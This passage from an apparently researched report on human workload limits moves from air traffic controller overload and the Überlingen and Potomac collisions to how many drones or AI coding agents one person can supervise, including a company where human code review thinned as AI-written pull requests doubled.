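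Suppose a group of controllers works 900 hours in moderate traffic, making one error every 100 hours, and 100 hours in heavy traffic, making three errors. They make nine errors in moderate traffic and three in heavy, so three-quarters of their errors happen in moderate traffic even though the error rate is three times as high in heavy traffic. Endsley and Rodgers note that the earlier studies can't rule out this explanation, because nobody knows how often high workload occurred.

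Dividing by hours would correct for this, but it can't supply data for traffic levels that controllers never face. If a sector breaks down at 25 aircraft and supervisors always split it at 18, the records stop at 18. They would look the same whether performance at 25 dropped sharply or declined gently. Controllers who space aircraft out or put them in holding patterns also keep the highest traffic levels out of the records.

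The few hours of very heavy traffic that do occur are also a biased sample. Suppose a supervisor splits the sector at 18 aircraft when a less experienced controller is working, but lets her best controller continue to 26. Every record of 26 aircraft would then come from someone who can handle it, and a planner might conclude that any controller could. The records could also overstate the danger of high aircraft counts if these occur mainly when forecasts fail or nobody is free to help.

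A controller's performance can also collapse without leaving a record. The controller who was startled by an aircraft during NASA's training had lost the picture, but no error occurred because the aircraft were at different altitudes. In real traffic, the log for that hour would contain nothing unusual. An error database therefore includes only lapses that coincided with two aircraft on converging paths, and some of those lapses had nothing to do with load.

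Operational data therefore can't show whether performance drops suddenly. Simulator experiments can test this safely, but so far they have mostly measured how hard controllers felt they were working.

### Überlingen, 2002

Accident investigators collect far more detail about a single controller than an error database does. For an accident to count as exhausted adaptation, the controller should have failed because she was already using her quickest methods and had nobody to take over some of the work. The National Research Council mentions a 1991 collision at Los Angeles airport between a landing airliner and a departing commuter aircraft on the runway, in which high workload was a contributing cause. Two later accidents show how hard it is to separate workload from other causes.

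On July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Russian Tupolev airliner collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident agency BFU, gives the death toll as 71. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that part of German airspace. Two were on duty that night, but one had gone for an extended break. According to a presentation on the website of ACGSC, a committee of aerospace control engineers, the remaining controller was working five aircraft and handed two of them to neighbouring centres about four minutes before the collision. Of the three left, two were on course to collide, and he was guiding the third, an Airbus, towards a landing at a smaller airport.

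The controller didn't realise soon enough that a collision was imminent, according to the chief investigator (quoted in RFE/RL, 2004). By the time the controller told the Tupolev to descend, it was too late to keep the aircraft safely apart. RFE/RL also reported that the investigators found him overworked, though this was their judgement after the event, not his own rating at the time. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* reports that the investigators held the Tupolev's crew partly responsible.

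Three aircraft is a very light load compared with any simulation described so far, so the amount of traffic did not overwhelm the controller. His difficulty was probably that he had to attend to the Airbus and the converging pair at the same time, with more than one workstation open. The systemic causes identified by the BFU, as listed in the Aviation Safety Network accident database, support this reading. The air navigation company had not made sure that controllers staffed all open workstations through the night, and for years it had tolerated one controller working alone while the other rested. The BFU also criticised the rules on aircraft collision-warning equipment as incomplete and partly contradictory.

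The accident therefore looks more like the distraction errors in Atlanta than like a controller running out of ways to adapt. The controller couldn't pass work to a colleague, the ordinary remedy, because his colleague was resting. This arrangement had presumably caused no visible trouble on most nights, when a controller didn't have to attend to two places at once.

### Washington, 2025

The collision near Reagan National Airport is a better candidate, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) partly blamed high workload. Its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), reconstructs the traffic on the frequency of the controller handling both airplanes and helicopters.

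| Time before the collision | Aircraft on the frequency | Helicopters among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| 13 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| 3½ minutes | 10 | 4 |
| 90 seconds | 12 | 5 |

He also made more radio transmissions, rising from about 4.5 a minute to about 7.7 in the last three minutes. He spent 49 per cent of the last 18 minutes speaking or listening to aircraft, and 60 per cent of the last two. According to the National Research Council, controllers report that their awareness of traffic suffers when this share reaches 50 per cent.

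Pilots were also waiting for replies. The crew of an American Airlines flight approaching to land first called at 20:46:19, at the same moment as an Air Force helicopter, which the controller told to stand by. The crew called again at 20:47:13, but a medical helicopter, also calling for the second time, partly blocked the transmission. The crew called a third time at 20:47:54, and the controller was talking to them five seconds later when two other aircraft collided.

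After the accident, the controller rated the traffic volume at 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 and its complexity at 3 or 4, although he had felt his workload easing. The tower's supervisor rated the volume at 3 and the complexity at 2. The supervisor said that in the last hour the tower had been working only "one helicopter at a time", but the recordings show three to five on the frequency. The accident must have affected both men's judgments. Still, the supervisor's account suggests that he wouldn't have noticed the controller's margin shrinking, even though he was in the same room and could hear the radio.

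The controller had adapted in several ways. The approach unit wasn't leaving the gaps between arrivals that the tower had requested, and airplanes were waiting to take off from runway 1, so he asked Flight 5342, the regional jet, to land on runway 33 instead. This helped with the departures but took the jet across the helicopter route. He then relied on visual separation, in which a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft becomes responsible for avoiding it. He also put off warning the jet's crew about the helicopter and attended to a departing airplane first, because he expected the jet to land before it could meet the helicopter. The NTSB concluded that he had put his duties in the wrong order and should have issued a safety alert to both crews.

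Visual separation takes little of a controller's time, but this tower already used it as its normal method. A former manager told investigators that the tower relied on pilots to keep helicopters and airplanes apart this way "99% of the time". The controller therefore had little left to switch to when traffic increased, and in this respect the accident resembles exhausted adaptation. He then omitted a warning, which directly protects separation.

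The tower as a whole, however, could still have adapted simply by assigning a separate controller to helicopters. Its procedures said that one should normally handle them until 21:30 on weekdays, but supervisors could combine the positions at their discretion. The positions had been combined since 15:40, and the tower staffed them separately for only about an hour and 20 minutes on the day of the accident. Three certified controllers were on a break when the aircraft collided, and the supervisor said he had enough people to split the positions if needed. The tower had also dropped its requirement to log the reason for combining them.

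A second controller might not have prevented the collision. The helicopter's instructor pilot said he could see the jet, but the NTSB thinks he was probably looking at another airplane lined up for runway 1. When the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, one of the helicopter's pilots pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction. Even so, the NTSB found that timely safety alerts could have led the crews to avoid each other, and a controller with fewer aircraft would have had more time to issue those alerts.

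The accident is therefore evidence of one overloaded position in a tower with spare capacity. It can't show how steeply performance falls with load, because the controller's mistakes came from the order in which he did things as well as from how much he had to do. The supervisor's only aid for judging when the risk had become too high was a list of factors to consider before combining positions. He had been supervising for nearly two and a half hours when the aircraft collided, and the NTSB recommended limits on how long supervisors may stay on position.

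## Signs that come before a breakdown

A useful warning in the Washington tower would have reached the supervisor in time for him to call a controller back from a break. Researchers have looked for such warning signs in controllers' behaviour, workload ratings, results and bodies, but they seldom report how often a sign appears when no breakdown follows.

### What controllers notice

Controllers watch themselves and each other for trouble, although nobody formally teaches them what to look for. For *Identifying Markers of Performance Decline in Air Traffic Controllers*, Edwards, Sharples and colleagues asked 22 controllers at the Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic, which signs go with high workload, low workload, stress and losing the picture. All 22 said they used such signs. NASA, the FAA and the American controllers' union then ran a larger project, described in *Behavioral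 Indicators in Air Traffic Control*, for which Edwards, Seely and colleagues interviewed 65 controllers from a tower, an approach facility and an en route centre. Only one, a trainee three months out of the academy, didn't recognise the idea.

The American controllers said that under high workload they stop knowing their next steps and calls from pilots surprise them. Their plan shrinks to the next few minutes, with no backup. They stop hearing pilots' readbacks. A colleague might notice them missing actions, mixing up call signs, overlooking aircraft or failing to see an easy solution. One controller also mentioned loud typing and stomping on the foot pedal.

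The signs are different when workload is low, as controllers sit back, chat, look away from the radar and let situations develop for longer. They also approve more requests from pilots, which can put aircraft in unfamiliar places. In one case, the crew of a tanker aircraft asked to fly a longer leg than usual. The controllers agreed and started talking among themselves, and the tanker flew 20 miles past where it should have been.

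For losing the picture, the Maastricht controllers distinguished a stage in which it is slipping from one in which it has gone.

| Stage | What the controller feels | What a colleague can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the picture | Trouble setting priorities, still thinking while giving a clearance, narrowed vision and hearing | Slow work, running behind, missed calls, less planning ahead |
| Picture lost | Everything is a surprise, no plan, no solution in sight, panic | Silence, head zigzagging across the screen, unsafe clearances, not knowing who is calling |

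Controllers in both studies described these stages only for heavy traffic. They said that in light traffic they often lose the picture all at once. Two Maastricht controllers, for example, each forgot an aircraft when they relaxed after finishing a job. These signs can therefore warn of overload, but probably not of the light-traffic lapses that are common in the error records.

Edwards and Kirwan, in *Working on the edge of performance*, quote a Maastricht controller who rejected the idea that the signs come first and then "suddenly, bang, you run over" the limit. The controller described the signs as part of the decline, "on the way down to losing control". If so, a fall that looks steep in the separation record follows a more gradual decline that a colleague could see. But people tend to remember the signs that preceded a bad hour and forget the same signs on days that ended well. Szczukowski,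 also speaking from experience, thought the feeling came much later.

### Who can see a sign

Controllers in both studies found signs easier to spot in a colleague than in themselves. Most could name their own signs, but three of the 22 in Maastricht said they knew when they were near their limit and couldn't explain how.

The Maastricht controllers described several chances to catch a problem. A controller may feel uncomfortable and change her method before her results suffer. If she misses the feeling, she may notice a sign in her own work. One controller said that when pilots ask him to repeat himself, he realises he has been talking too fast and slows down. If she misses both, the planning controller beside her may notice and start checking each clearance or solving conflicts before they reach her. New controllers are worst at noticing their own signs, so they depend most on this colleague.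 A controller working alone, as in Zurich in 2002, has no colleague to notice the signs.

A change of method can be a sign. When they feel pressed, Maastricht controllers go "back to basics", put safety ahead of efficiency, and sometimes talk continuously so that nobody can interrupt. One said that when someone is being extra careful, it is probably because they feel they have to be. This may be the earliest sign a colleague can see, because it appears while the results are still good, and it fits Sperandio's suggestion that changes in procedure could indicate load. But the colleague has to know how the controller normally works, because someone as thorough as Ben, who double-checks every shortcut in light traffic, always looks extra careful.

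Edwards and Kirwan warn that automation can remove warning signs. If controllers send clearances as data messages instead of speaking, nobody can hear them talking too fast. New equipment may bring its own signs, but controllers need time to learn them, and until then they may have no warning.

### How often a sign is wrong

The interviews show which signs controllers believe in, but Edwards and colleagues say that researchers must still test whether the signs are valid and reliable. In their proposal for the American project, NASA/FAA planned to count how many controllers named each sign, but the paper lists the signs without counts. Even a full count would only measure agreement among controllers, who could all be wrong about the same sign.

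Some signs have more than one meaning. Maastricht controllers listed overlooking aircraft as a sign of both high and low workload, and the American lists include mixing up call signs under both high workload and fatigue. A supervisor who only sees a controller overlook an aircraft can't tell whether to reduce her traffic or help her become more alert. Maastricht controllers also said that a person under stress may speak louder or more quietly, so the useful sign is a change from that person's usual voice.

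Breakdowns are rare, so even a good warning sign will usually be a false alarm. Suppose that, if nobody stepped in, controllers would break down in one busy hour out of 200, and that a sign appears before 90% of breakdowns but also in 5% of other busy hours. In 2,000 busy hours, the sign would appear before 9 of the 10 breakdowns and in about 100 hours that would have passed without one. If a supervisor sent help every time the sign appeared, the help would be needed about one time in 12.

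That may be good enough if a spare controller is available. If help is scarce, the supervisor could wait until two such signs appear together. If the signs were independent, about 8 alarms in 13 would be real, and she would miss two breakdowns in ten instead of one. In practice they would not be independent. A controller with a poor headset might both raise her voice and ask pilots to repeat themselves, even with plenty of capacity to spare.

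### The redline

When controllers rate their own workload, the supervisor does not have to infer it from their voice or posture. To use the rating as a warning, the supervisor needs to know where on the scale the redline lies. Researchers can find the redline by making a task harder in steps and noting the rating at which performance first drops below a chosen standard.

In 1988, Reid and Colle tried to set a redline, the score above which performance is likely to suffer, for the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique. In this technique, people rate their time pressure, mental effort and stress, and a formula turns the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. They put the redline at 40, give or take 10, based mostly on laboratory tasks. A later test with a simulated air-to-ground combat mission produced a value in the same range, which is encouraging because the mission had little in common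 with the laboratory tasks.

The range is wide, though. On the FAA's scale from 1 to 10, ratings rose by about 0.3 points for each extra aircraft, so an uncertainty of a fifth of the scale would cover about six aircraft. In NASA's load test, the maximum load and an unmanageable one were two to four aircraft apart. This comparison is rough because it mixes two scales, but it suggests that a supervisor couldn't use a redline of this kind to tell which side of the limit a controller was on.

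Where the redline is drawn also matters. OGHFA's *Workload*, a briefing note from a human factors guide for aircraft operators, reproduces a six-level scheme that Dick de Waard published in 1996. At the best level, people do well without special effort. As load rises, they do equally well only by trying harder, then they do worse, and finally they do badly however hard they try. When they have too little to do, they first need effort to stay alert and then start to fail. A redline drawn where people begin to try harder gives a warning while results are still good, but a busy controller may spend much of an ordinary shift above it. Drawing it where results begin to fall gives no advance warning.

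According to OGHFA, workload grows over time even if the load is constant, until people run out of resources and drop the least important parts of the task to make it manageable. A workload rating of 35 after ten minutes may therefore mean something different from a rating of 35 after two hours, particularly if the controller reached the second rating by giving up part of her job. Edwards (2013), in *Human Performance in Air Traffic Control*, studied several influences at once in an experiment with students, including workload, fatigue and stress. Some of them rose and fell together and may add up in their effect on performance. A tired controller could then fail at a workload she would normally cope with.

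*Design Matters* (2025) reports that scores on the NASA Task Load Index, the scale Szalma and Teo used, depend on how the scale looks and whether researchers round the answers. Neither is standard across studies, so a redline found with one version may not apply to another.

In *In search of the redline*, Young (2021) calls the redlines of overload and underload elusive. He writes that researchers broadly agree that workload has several dimensions, and they broadly agree on the main ways to measure it, but after decades of work they have no real consensus on what it is.

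Workload ratings can also fail to rise when they should, as they did for Szalma and Teo's students and for half of the FAA's radar controllers. Stevens, Fisher and Frame (2023), in *A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation*, found something similar with eight people who searched pictures and radio channels for a target and then made a decision. In the harder of two half-hour sessions, people answered more slowly, but their accuracy didn't change significantly, and their average workload rating was 59.0, compared with 60.1 in the easy session. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but response time was the only one of the three measures that changed with the extra difficulty. A supervisor could measure response time without questioning the controller, for instance by recording how long pilots wait for a reply.

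### Detecting breakdown from performance

In *Detection of Operator Performance Breakdown as an Automation Triggering Mechanism*, Yoo, Lee and Landry wanted a computer to recognise breakdown so that it could step in and help. They defined breakdown as performance that stays below a minimum standard for longer than a set time. The time limit excludes the brief slips that everyone makes and recovers from.

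Fifteen people with no experience of the tasks did three of them at once for 18 minutes. The main task was to keep a drifting target in the centre of a screen with a joystick, and it became harder every two minutes, through nine levels. They also had to respond to warning lights and gauges within five seconds and keep two fuel tanks at a set level. The difficulty of these side tasks did not change. Participants were to say when they felt they had broken down, and 12 reported this.

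Yoo and colleagues then searched the tracking record for a rule that matched those reports. Each rule flagged times when the target had been more than a set number of pixels off centre for more than a set number of seconds. They tried 25 combinations of distance and duration, and the table gives averages for five of them. The middle columns show shares of time, so 73 per cent means that the rule flagged 73 per cent of the period after a participant had reported breaking down.

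| Rule | Breakdown time flagged | Normal time wrongly flagged | Delay in detecting breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 pixels for 10 seconds | 89% | 56% | 8 seconds |
| Over 15 pixels for 10 seconds | 73% | 27% | 15 seconds |
| Over 20 pixels for 10 seconds | 62% | 14% | 86 seconds |
| Over 25 pixels for 10 seconds | 52% | 8% | 113 seconds |
| Over 25 pixels for 25 seconds | 41% | 2% | 141 seconds |

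The rule that responds fastest gives a false alarm more than half the time. Raising the standard from 10 to 25 pixels removes most of the false alarms, but the computer then detects the breakdown almost two minutes late. These delays are measured from the moment of breakdown, so even the best rule detects a failure instead of predicting one. Yoo and colleagues call for research on reliable precursors.

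Yoo and colleagues' scoring may hide some warning signs, however. They counted a flag raised a minute before a participant reported breaking down as a false alarm, although a supervisor would have welcomed it. They could test whether early flags are useful by separating those in the last few minutes before breakdown from those in the easy period at the start. But the difficulty only increased, so a breakdown was bound to follow nearly every flag eventually. A proper test would also need runs in which the work became hard and then eased off.

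Rules worked better when Yoo and colleagues chose one for each person. For one participant, the best rule caught practically all the breakdown time with almost no false alarms. For another, the best rule still flagged 40 per cent of normal time and missed 30 per cent of breakdown time. These figures probably overstate the rules' accuracy, because the researchers chose and tested each rule on the same recording.

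In *Detection of operator performance breakdown in a multitask environment*, Yoo tested whether the rules would last by bringing the same 15 people back for a second experiment. The same 12 reported breaking down, but the rules that had fitted them the first time were not reliable the second time. A supervisor using such a system would have to recalibrate it repeatedly for each controller, which would mean letting each of them break down in a simulator.

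The 12 reports are uncertain evidence of breakdown. The participant with the smallest average tracking error of the 15 reported a breakdown, while one of the three who never reported one had the third-largest error. People seem to differ in what they call a breakdown, or in how much error they tolerate before they feel they have lost control.

In a third experiment, Yoo removed the side tasks and raised the difficulty of tracking in much the same way. Nobody reported breaking down, so a forecast based only on tracking difficulty would have wrongly predicted a breakdown for everyone. This also suggests that taking minor jobs away from a struggling controller may be enough to prevent a breakdown. Watching how she does those jobs could help too, because her performance on them might decline before her performance on the main task. This is perhaps what happened when the second controller in NASA's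 load test cut back on monitoring. Yoo and colleagues recorded errors on the side tasks, but their rules used only the tracking.

### Pupils, pulse and brain

Effort changes the body, so a sensor might detect it even when the controller is performing well and says she is fine. The US Army hopes to monitor helicopter pilots this way. *A Case for a Measurement of Incremental Workload* (Vogl, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) reviews the possible measures, including pupil size, heartbeat, breathing, sweating, and the brain's electrical activity and oxygen supply. It concludes that researchers don't yet know which measures work best, how to fit the sensors into a cockpit, or how to present the data so that someone can act on it immediately.

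Pupils widen when people concentrate. In 1996 Eric Granholm and colleagues measured people's pupils as they listened to strings of 5, 9 or 13 digits and tried to remember them. The pupils widened while the load was within people's capacity, changed little near the limit, and began to narrow beyond it. In 2014 Gautier Durantin and colleagues reported a similar reversal in brain activity when twelve volunteers steered a simulated aircraft after a moving target. At the hardest setting, the front of the brain became less active, and a measure based on variation in their heartbeat also dropped.

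A supervisor who watches only pupil size could misread it, because the same size can occur on both sides of the controller's limit. A narrowing pupil could mean that the work has become easier or that the controller has given up on part of it, as in Hockey's disengaged mode. The supervisor would have to compare pupil size with traffic. If the pupil stops widening while traffic is rising, the controller may be near her limit. If it starts to narrow while traffic is still rising, she has probably passed it. Only the levelling off comes early enough to help, but it is harder to see than the narrowing, especially since pupils also respond to the brightness of the screen.

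Both experiments used laboratory tasks far simpler than a busy sector. Lemetti and colleagues recorded controllers' eyes, but at only three levels of load, so their data don't show whether the laboratory results hold for controllers. Heart rate has been a less useful sign. Yoo's second study, the experiment closest to the question, recorded participants' pulse and found no evidence that it could identify the moment of breakdown. Controllers do name a faster heartbeat as a sign, but the American list puts it under high workload and the Maastricht list under stress, and a difficult phone call before the shift could presumably cause it too.

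### Larger fluctuations and slower recovery

Scientists call the slower recovery before a sudden jump critical slowing down, and it produces statistical signs. Fluctuations grow because new disturbances add to old ones that have not yet faded. Successive readings also become more alike because each still contains much of the previous disturbance.

The cusp model gives a rough estimate of the size of these changes. Let x be the difference between a controller's reply time and its usual value. If x shrinks at a rate of k times its size while small random disturbances keep changing it, the variance of x is proportional to 1/k, and the correlation between two readings taken a time t apart is e^(−kt). The table applies this to the cusp with b = 3, which jumps at a load of 2.

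| Load (a) | Speed of recovery (k) | Typical fluctuation, compared with load 0 | Correlation between readings 0.25 time units apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 4.04 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| 1.9 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 0.75 |

A supervisor wouldn't need to interrupt the controller to time her recoveries, because the ordinary variation in her reply times gives the same information. But this variation grows only slightly at first. Distinguishing a fluctuation of 1.2 from one of 1.0 with reasonable confidence takes about 100 independent readings at each load. At one reading per aircraft and 22 aircraft every ten minutes, that is about 45 minutes of steady traffic per load. The increase to 2.3 takes far fewer readings to detect, but by then the load is almost at the jump.

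Fluctuations can also grow when no jump is coming. The simple queue described earlier has no tipping point, yet the number of aircraft present varies more as the controller gets busier. The standard deviation of that number is about 2 when she is busy 60 per cent of the time, 4.5 at 80 per cent and 24 at 96 per cent. Larger fluctuations are therefore a reasonable sign that the margin is shrinking, whether performance beyond it falls steeply or gradually.

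A single large disturbance, such as the 90-second radio problem in the earlier example, can cause a breakdown without any of these signs appearing first. The controller's reply times in the hour before the radio problem would have been the same if the problem had been shorter.

In 2011 Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported testing the idea on a whole lake. They gradually added predatory fish and saw the statistical signs more than a year before the food web finished changing. In a control room, the signs would have to be detected within minutes, and controllers change their methods as they work, which itself alters the fluctuations. Neither Yoo's experiments nor NASA's load test included a check for these signs in people. Yoo's recordings would allow a test, because they include tracking error measured every second up to a reported breakdown. However, each level of difficulty lasted only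 two minutes, and readings a second apart are far from independent.

### Which signs deserve trust

Visible changes in behaviour are the best-supported signs of overload. Controllers in Maastricht and the United States named much the same changes without formal training in them, and colleagues can notice some of them while the controller is still performing well. Their accuracy is unknown, so they are better used as a reason to look closer or offer help than as the basis for an automatic rule. Slower responses are also a promising sign, but the evidence for them is weaker.

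Ratings and performance thresholds have had harder tests and have done poorly as general alarms. They may still work for a particular person whose habits the supervisor or the computer has learned, but Yoo's second experiment makes even that doubtful. Pupil and brain activity measurements can detect overload in the laboratory, and could plausibly do so in a control room. The case presented here for using fluctuation statistics with human operators is mathematical.

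NASA's traffic load test would be good for measuring how accurate the behavioural signs are. An observer who didn't know the traffic level could note the time of each late handoff or missed call in every run. Comparing the runs that became unmanageable with those that didn't would show how often each sign was wrong and how many minutes of warning it gave.

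## How people perform when supervising many machines

A controller can leave most aircraft alone between clearances because a pilot is flying each one. Someone who supervises several drones or AI programs similarly steps in when one needs attention. In the 2000s the US military needed two people to run a single drone and wanted one person to run several, so researchers used simulators to test how many machines an operator could handle. Some of these experiments found a number of machines at which performance fell. Studies of people overseeing AI have mostly measured performance at whatever load those people already had.

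### Missiles and drones

In an experiment that Cummings and Guerlain published in 2007, 42 US Navy personnel supervised missiles that flew themselves, redirecting them in flight to urgent new targets while doing side tasks. Operators coped with up to 12 missiles, but with 16 they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance is likely to decline significantly once an operator is busy more than 70 per cent of the time. They pointed to a similar decline in air traffic controllers, who do worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

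The operators worked with 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and their performance began to decline somewhere between 12 and 16. Three levels of load are too few to show how steep the decline was. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft* cites this work for 16 as the most that one person can supervise. But performance had already declined at 16, so 12 is the safer figure.

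Other experiments found lower limits on how many vehicles one person could supervise. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed these experiments and found that the limit was higher when the vehicles were more automated.

| Machines | Number per operator | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Army reconnaissance drones | 1 or 2 | With two, operators spotted 79% of unexpected targets, down from 92% with one |
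| Drones with several levels of automation | Up to 4 | Operators did best when the computer had to ask before acting |
| Combat drones that proposed targets and routes | 4, 6 or 8 | Operators began to approve proposals automatically, and the designers settled on 4 |
| Munitions that coordinated among themselves | Up to 8 | Researchers judged 8 manageable, assuming automation that was not yet in service |

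Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that the numbers are hard to compare, because "control" meant flying the vehicle in one experiment and approving its plans in another. Reconnaissance drones are the clearest case of a hidden loss in performance. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency, operators did most of the job about as well with two drones as with one. Their search for unexpected targets along the way, a side task, suffered most.

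Operators of combat drones instead fell into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and with more automation they attacked more things that weren't targets. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues connect this with the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three people. The Patriot operators had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision and didn't. Besides the time pressure, confusing displays and a lack of training contributed.

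People may also stop checking a machine because it is usually right, even when they have plenty of time. The Defense Intelligence Agency describes a simulator experiment in which 12 student pilots had an aid that warned them of approaching traffic. When more than about 80 per cent of its warnings were correct, the pilots confirmed them less carefully and didn't regularly look for aircraft that the aid had missed. So a supervisor who sees an operator approve everything can't tell whether the operator is overloaded or trusts the machine.

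### Calculating how many machines one person can handle

Cummings worked with Mitchell on a way to estimate an operator's limit without testing every number of machines. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, begin with an existing formula for fan-out, the number of machines that one person can keep working acceptably. Let N be the neglect time, which is how long a machine can run alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Let I be the interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to put it right. Fan-out is then

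F = (N + I) / I = N/I + 1

Suppose a drone runs alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention. Each 11-minute cycle takes one minute of the operator's time, so 11 drones fill her time exactly. The formula thus assumes that she is busy 100 per cent of the time and that no drone ever waits. If her performance begins to suffer when she is busy 70 per cent of the time, she can manage only seven drones.

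Drones do wait, however. Two may need help at once, or the operator may not have noticed that one is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell add an average waiting time, W, to the interaction time:

F = N / (I + W) + 1

If each drone waits two minutes for its one minute of attention, fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, falls from 11 to about four. Cummings and Mitchell studied the effect of waiting in a simulation where one person supervised four drones attacking enemy air defences. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by up to 67 per cent, and most of the waiting arose because operators hadn't noticed a problem. Even in a highly automated version, where the computer acted unless the operator vetoed it, the prediction fell by 36 per cent.

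An operator isn't busy with a problem she hasn't noticed, so drones could be waiting for help while her share of busy time looks safe. Cummings and Mitchell also kept the number of drones at four throughout the simulation, so they didn't test the numbers that the formula predicted. Waits would presumably grow with more drones, which would make those predictions too high. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula only as an upper limit.

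The 70 per cent threshold is useful but has no obvious special significance. In the simple queue described earlier, delay rises smoothly through 70 per cent, so the threshold depends on how much delay the task can tolerate. It also depends on the operator's methods, because someone who is fully occupied may still be able to switch to quicker ones. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, makes the related objection that people draw on partly separate mental resources for tasks such as listening and looking, and that nobody has found a single scale of demand on which to mark a redline.

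### The scale of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a many-step task, such as fixing a software fault, with little help. The AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at a time on its most-used internal platform for research and engineering. The load on each person also depends on how long agents work alone and how much attention they then need. If an agent works for an hour and then needs five minutes of someone's attention, one person can supervise 13 agents (a fan-out of 13), and 30,000 agents would fully occupy about 2,300 people. If it needs one minute, fan-out is 61 and about 490 people would be enough.

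Many agents in ordinary use need people more often than that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises Pan and colleagues' study of 86 systems in use across 26 fields. In 68 per cent of them, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 per cent relied mainly on people to judge the results.

The load also depends on more than how often an agent is right. The same paper cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the first system's work and 29.6 per cent of the second's, so the first required about a third more checking. The second system may have been better at flagging its doubtful answers, so that people spent less time on correct ones.

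The fan-out formula fits AI agents less well than drones in one respect. A drone performs worse while it waits for its operator, so somebody eventually has to deal with it. When an agent finishes a piece of software, the person responsible can approve it unread, and it still goes into use. Interaction time is therefore partly a choice, much like a controller's time per aircraft, but a reviewer's minimum can be close to zero, whereas a controller's is set by the calls she has to answer.

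### What people do when they oversee agents

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers who used software agents said they rarely monitored them in real time. They checked the finished work, and how much they checked depended on the kind of task. They may have remembered checking more than they did, but their accounts suggest that the load comes from reviewing finished work, whereas a drone supervisor has to follow events as they happen.

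*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects, which are faults that produce no visible error. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the particular fault. Each person oversaw only one agent, so high load is unlikely to explain the misses. A study that adds agents one at a time may therefore find a plateau on which people miss a steady share of faults from the start.

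How long checking takes depends on what the person sees. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer on someone's behalf. Such agents usually list the steps they took. Focusing on the steps gave people useful context but could also give them a reason to rely on the agent too much. A new display reduced the time people spent finding errors, so two reviewers with the same number of agents can have quite different workloads. Better equipment had the same effect on controllers in the 1970s.

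An experiment in *ParallelPilot* (2026) measured how many coding agents people ran at once, with and without a tool that helped coordinate them. The participants had little experience of running several agents. With the tool, they used 3.25 agents at a time on average, about one more than without it, and completed more work in less time. Their ratings of how far they controlled the agents and trusted the output rose slightly, but by amounts that chance could explain. They also predicted that they could comfortably supervise 1.44 more agents in future. The 3.25 is the number they ran, which may be well below the number at which they would have begun to fail.

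### A company that doubled its output

The largest change in load comes from a mid-sized software company, where *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers there submit their work as pull requests, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before they merge into the shared code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure. About 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

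Because more developers were also contributing, the company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount to read grew even more than the number of pull requests.

Reviewers responded by skipping more pull requests rather than giving each one half as much attention. The share that received any human review fell from 89 per cent to 68, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39 per cent to 21. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from 19 per cent to 84. For every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025, it handled 310 in April 2026. The table applies the human review and comment shares to both numbers.

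| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Change per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.1 times |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 | 1.9 times |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 | 6 times |

By a rough calculation, reviewers commented on hardly more pull requests than before. A direct count by He and colleagues agrees, with the median reviewer commenting on about three a month throughout while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for close reading and to have handled the rest with quicker methods, as a controller does when she stops offering pilots shortcuts. But a silent approval can follow a careful reading, and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent on each one.

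Delay is the measure that most clearly got worse. The 90th-percentile completion time for merged pull requests peaked at about 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026. For those that a person commented on, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure recovered because the company sent fewer pull requests through careful review, not because reviewers became faster. Delay in the controller's queue likewise built up until she shortened her method, then largely disappeared.

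The company's measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91 per cent to 85, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. After an AI-written pull request, developers opened more bug fixes in the same part of the code, but the number of new features rose by about as much, so they seem to have been busier generally rather than repairing mistakes.

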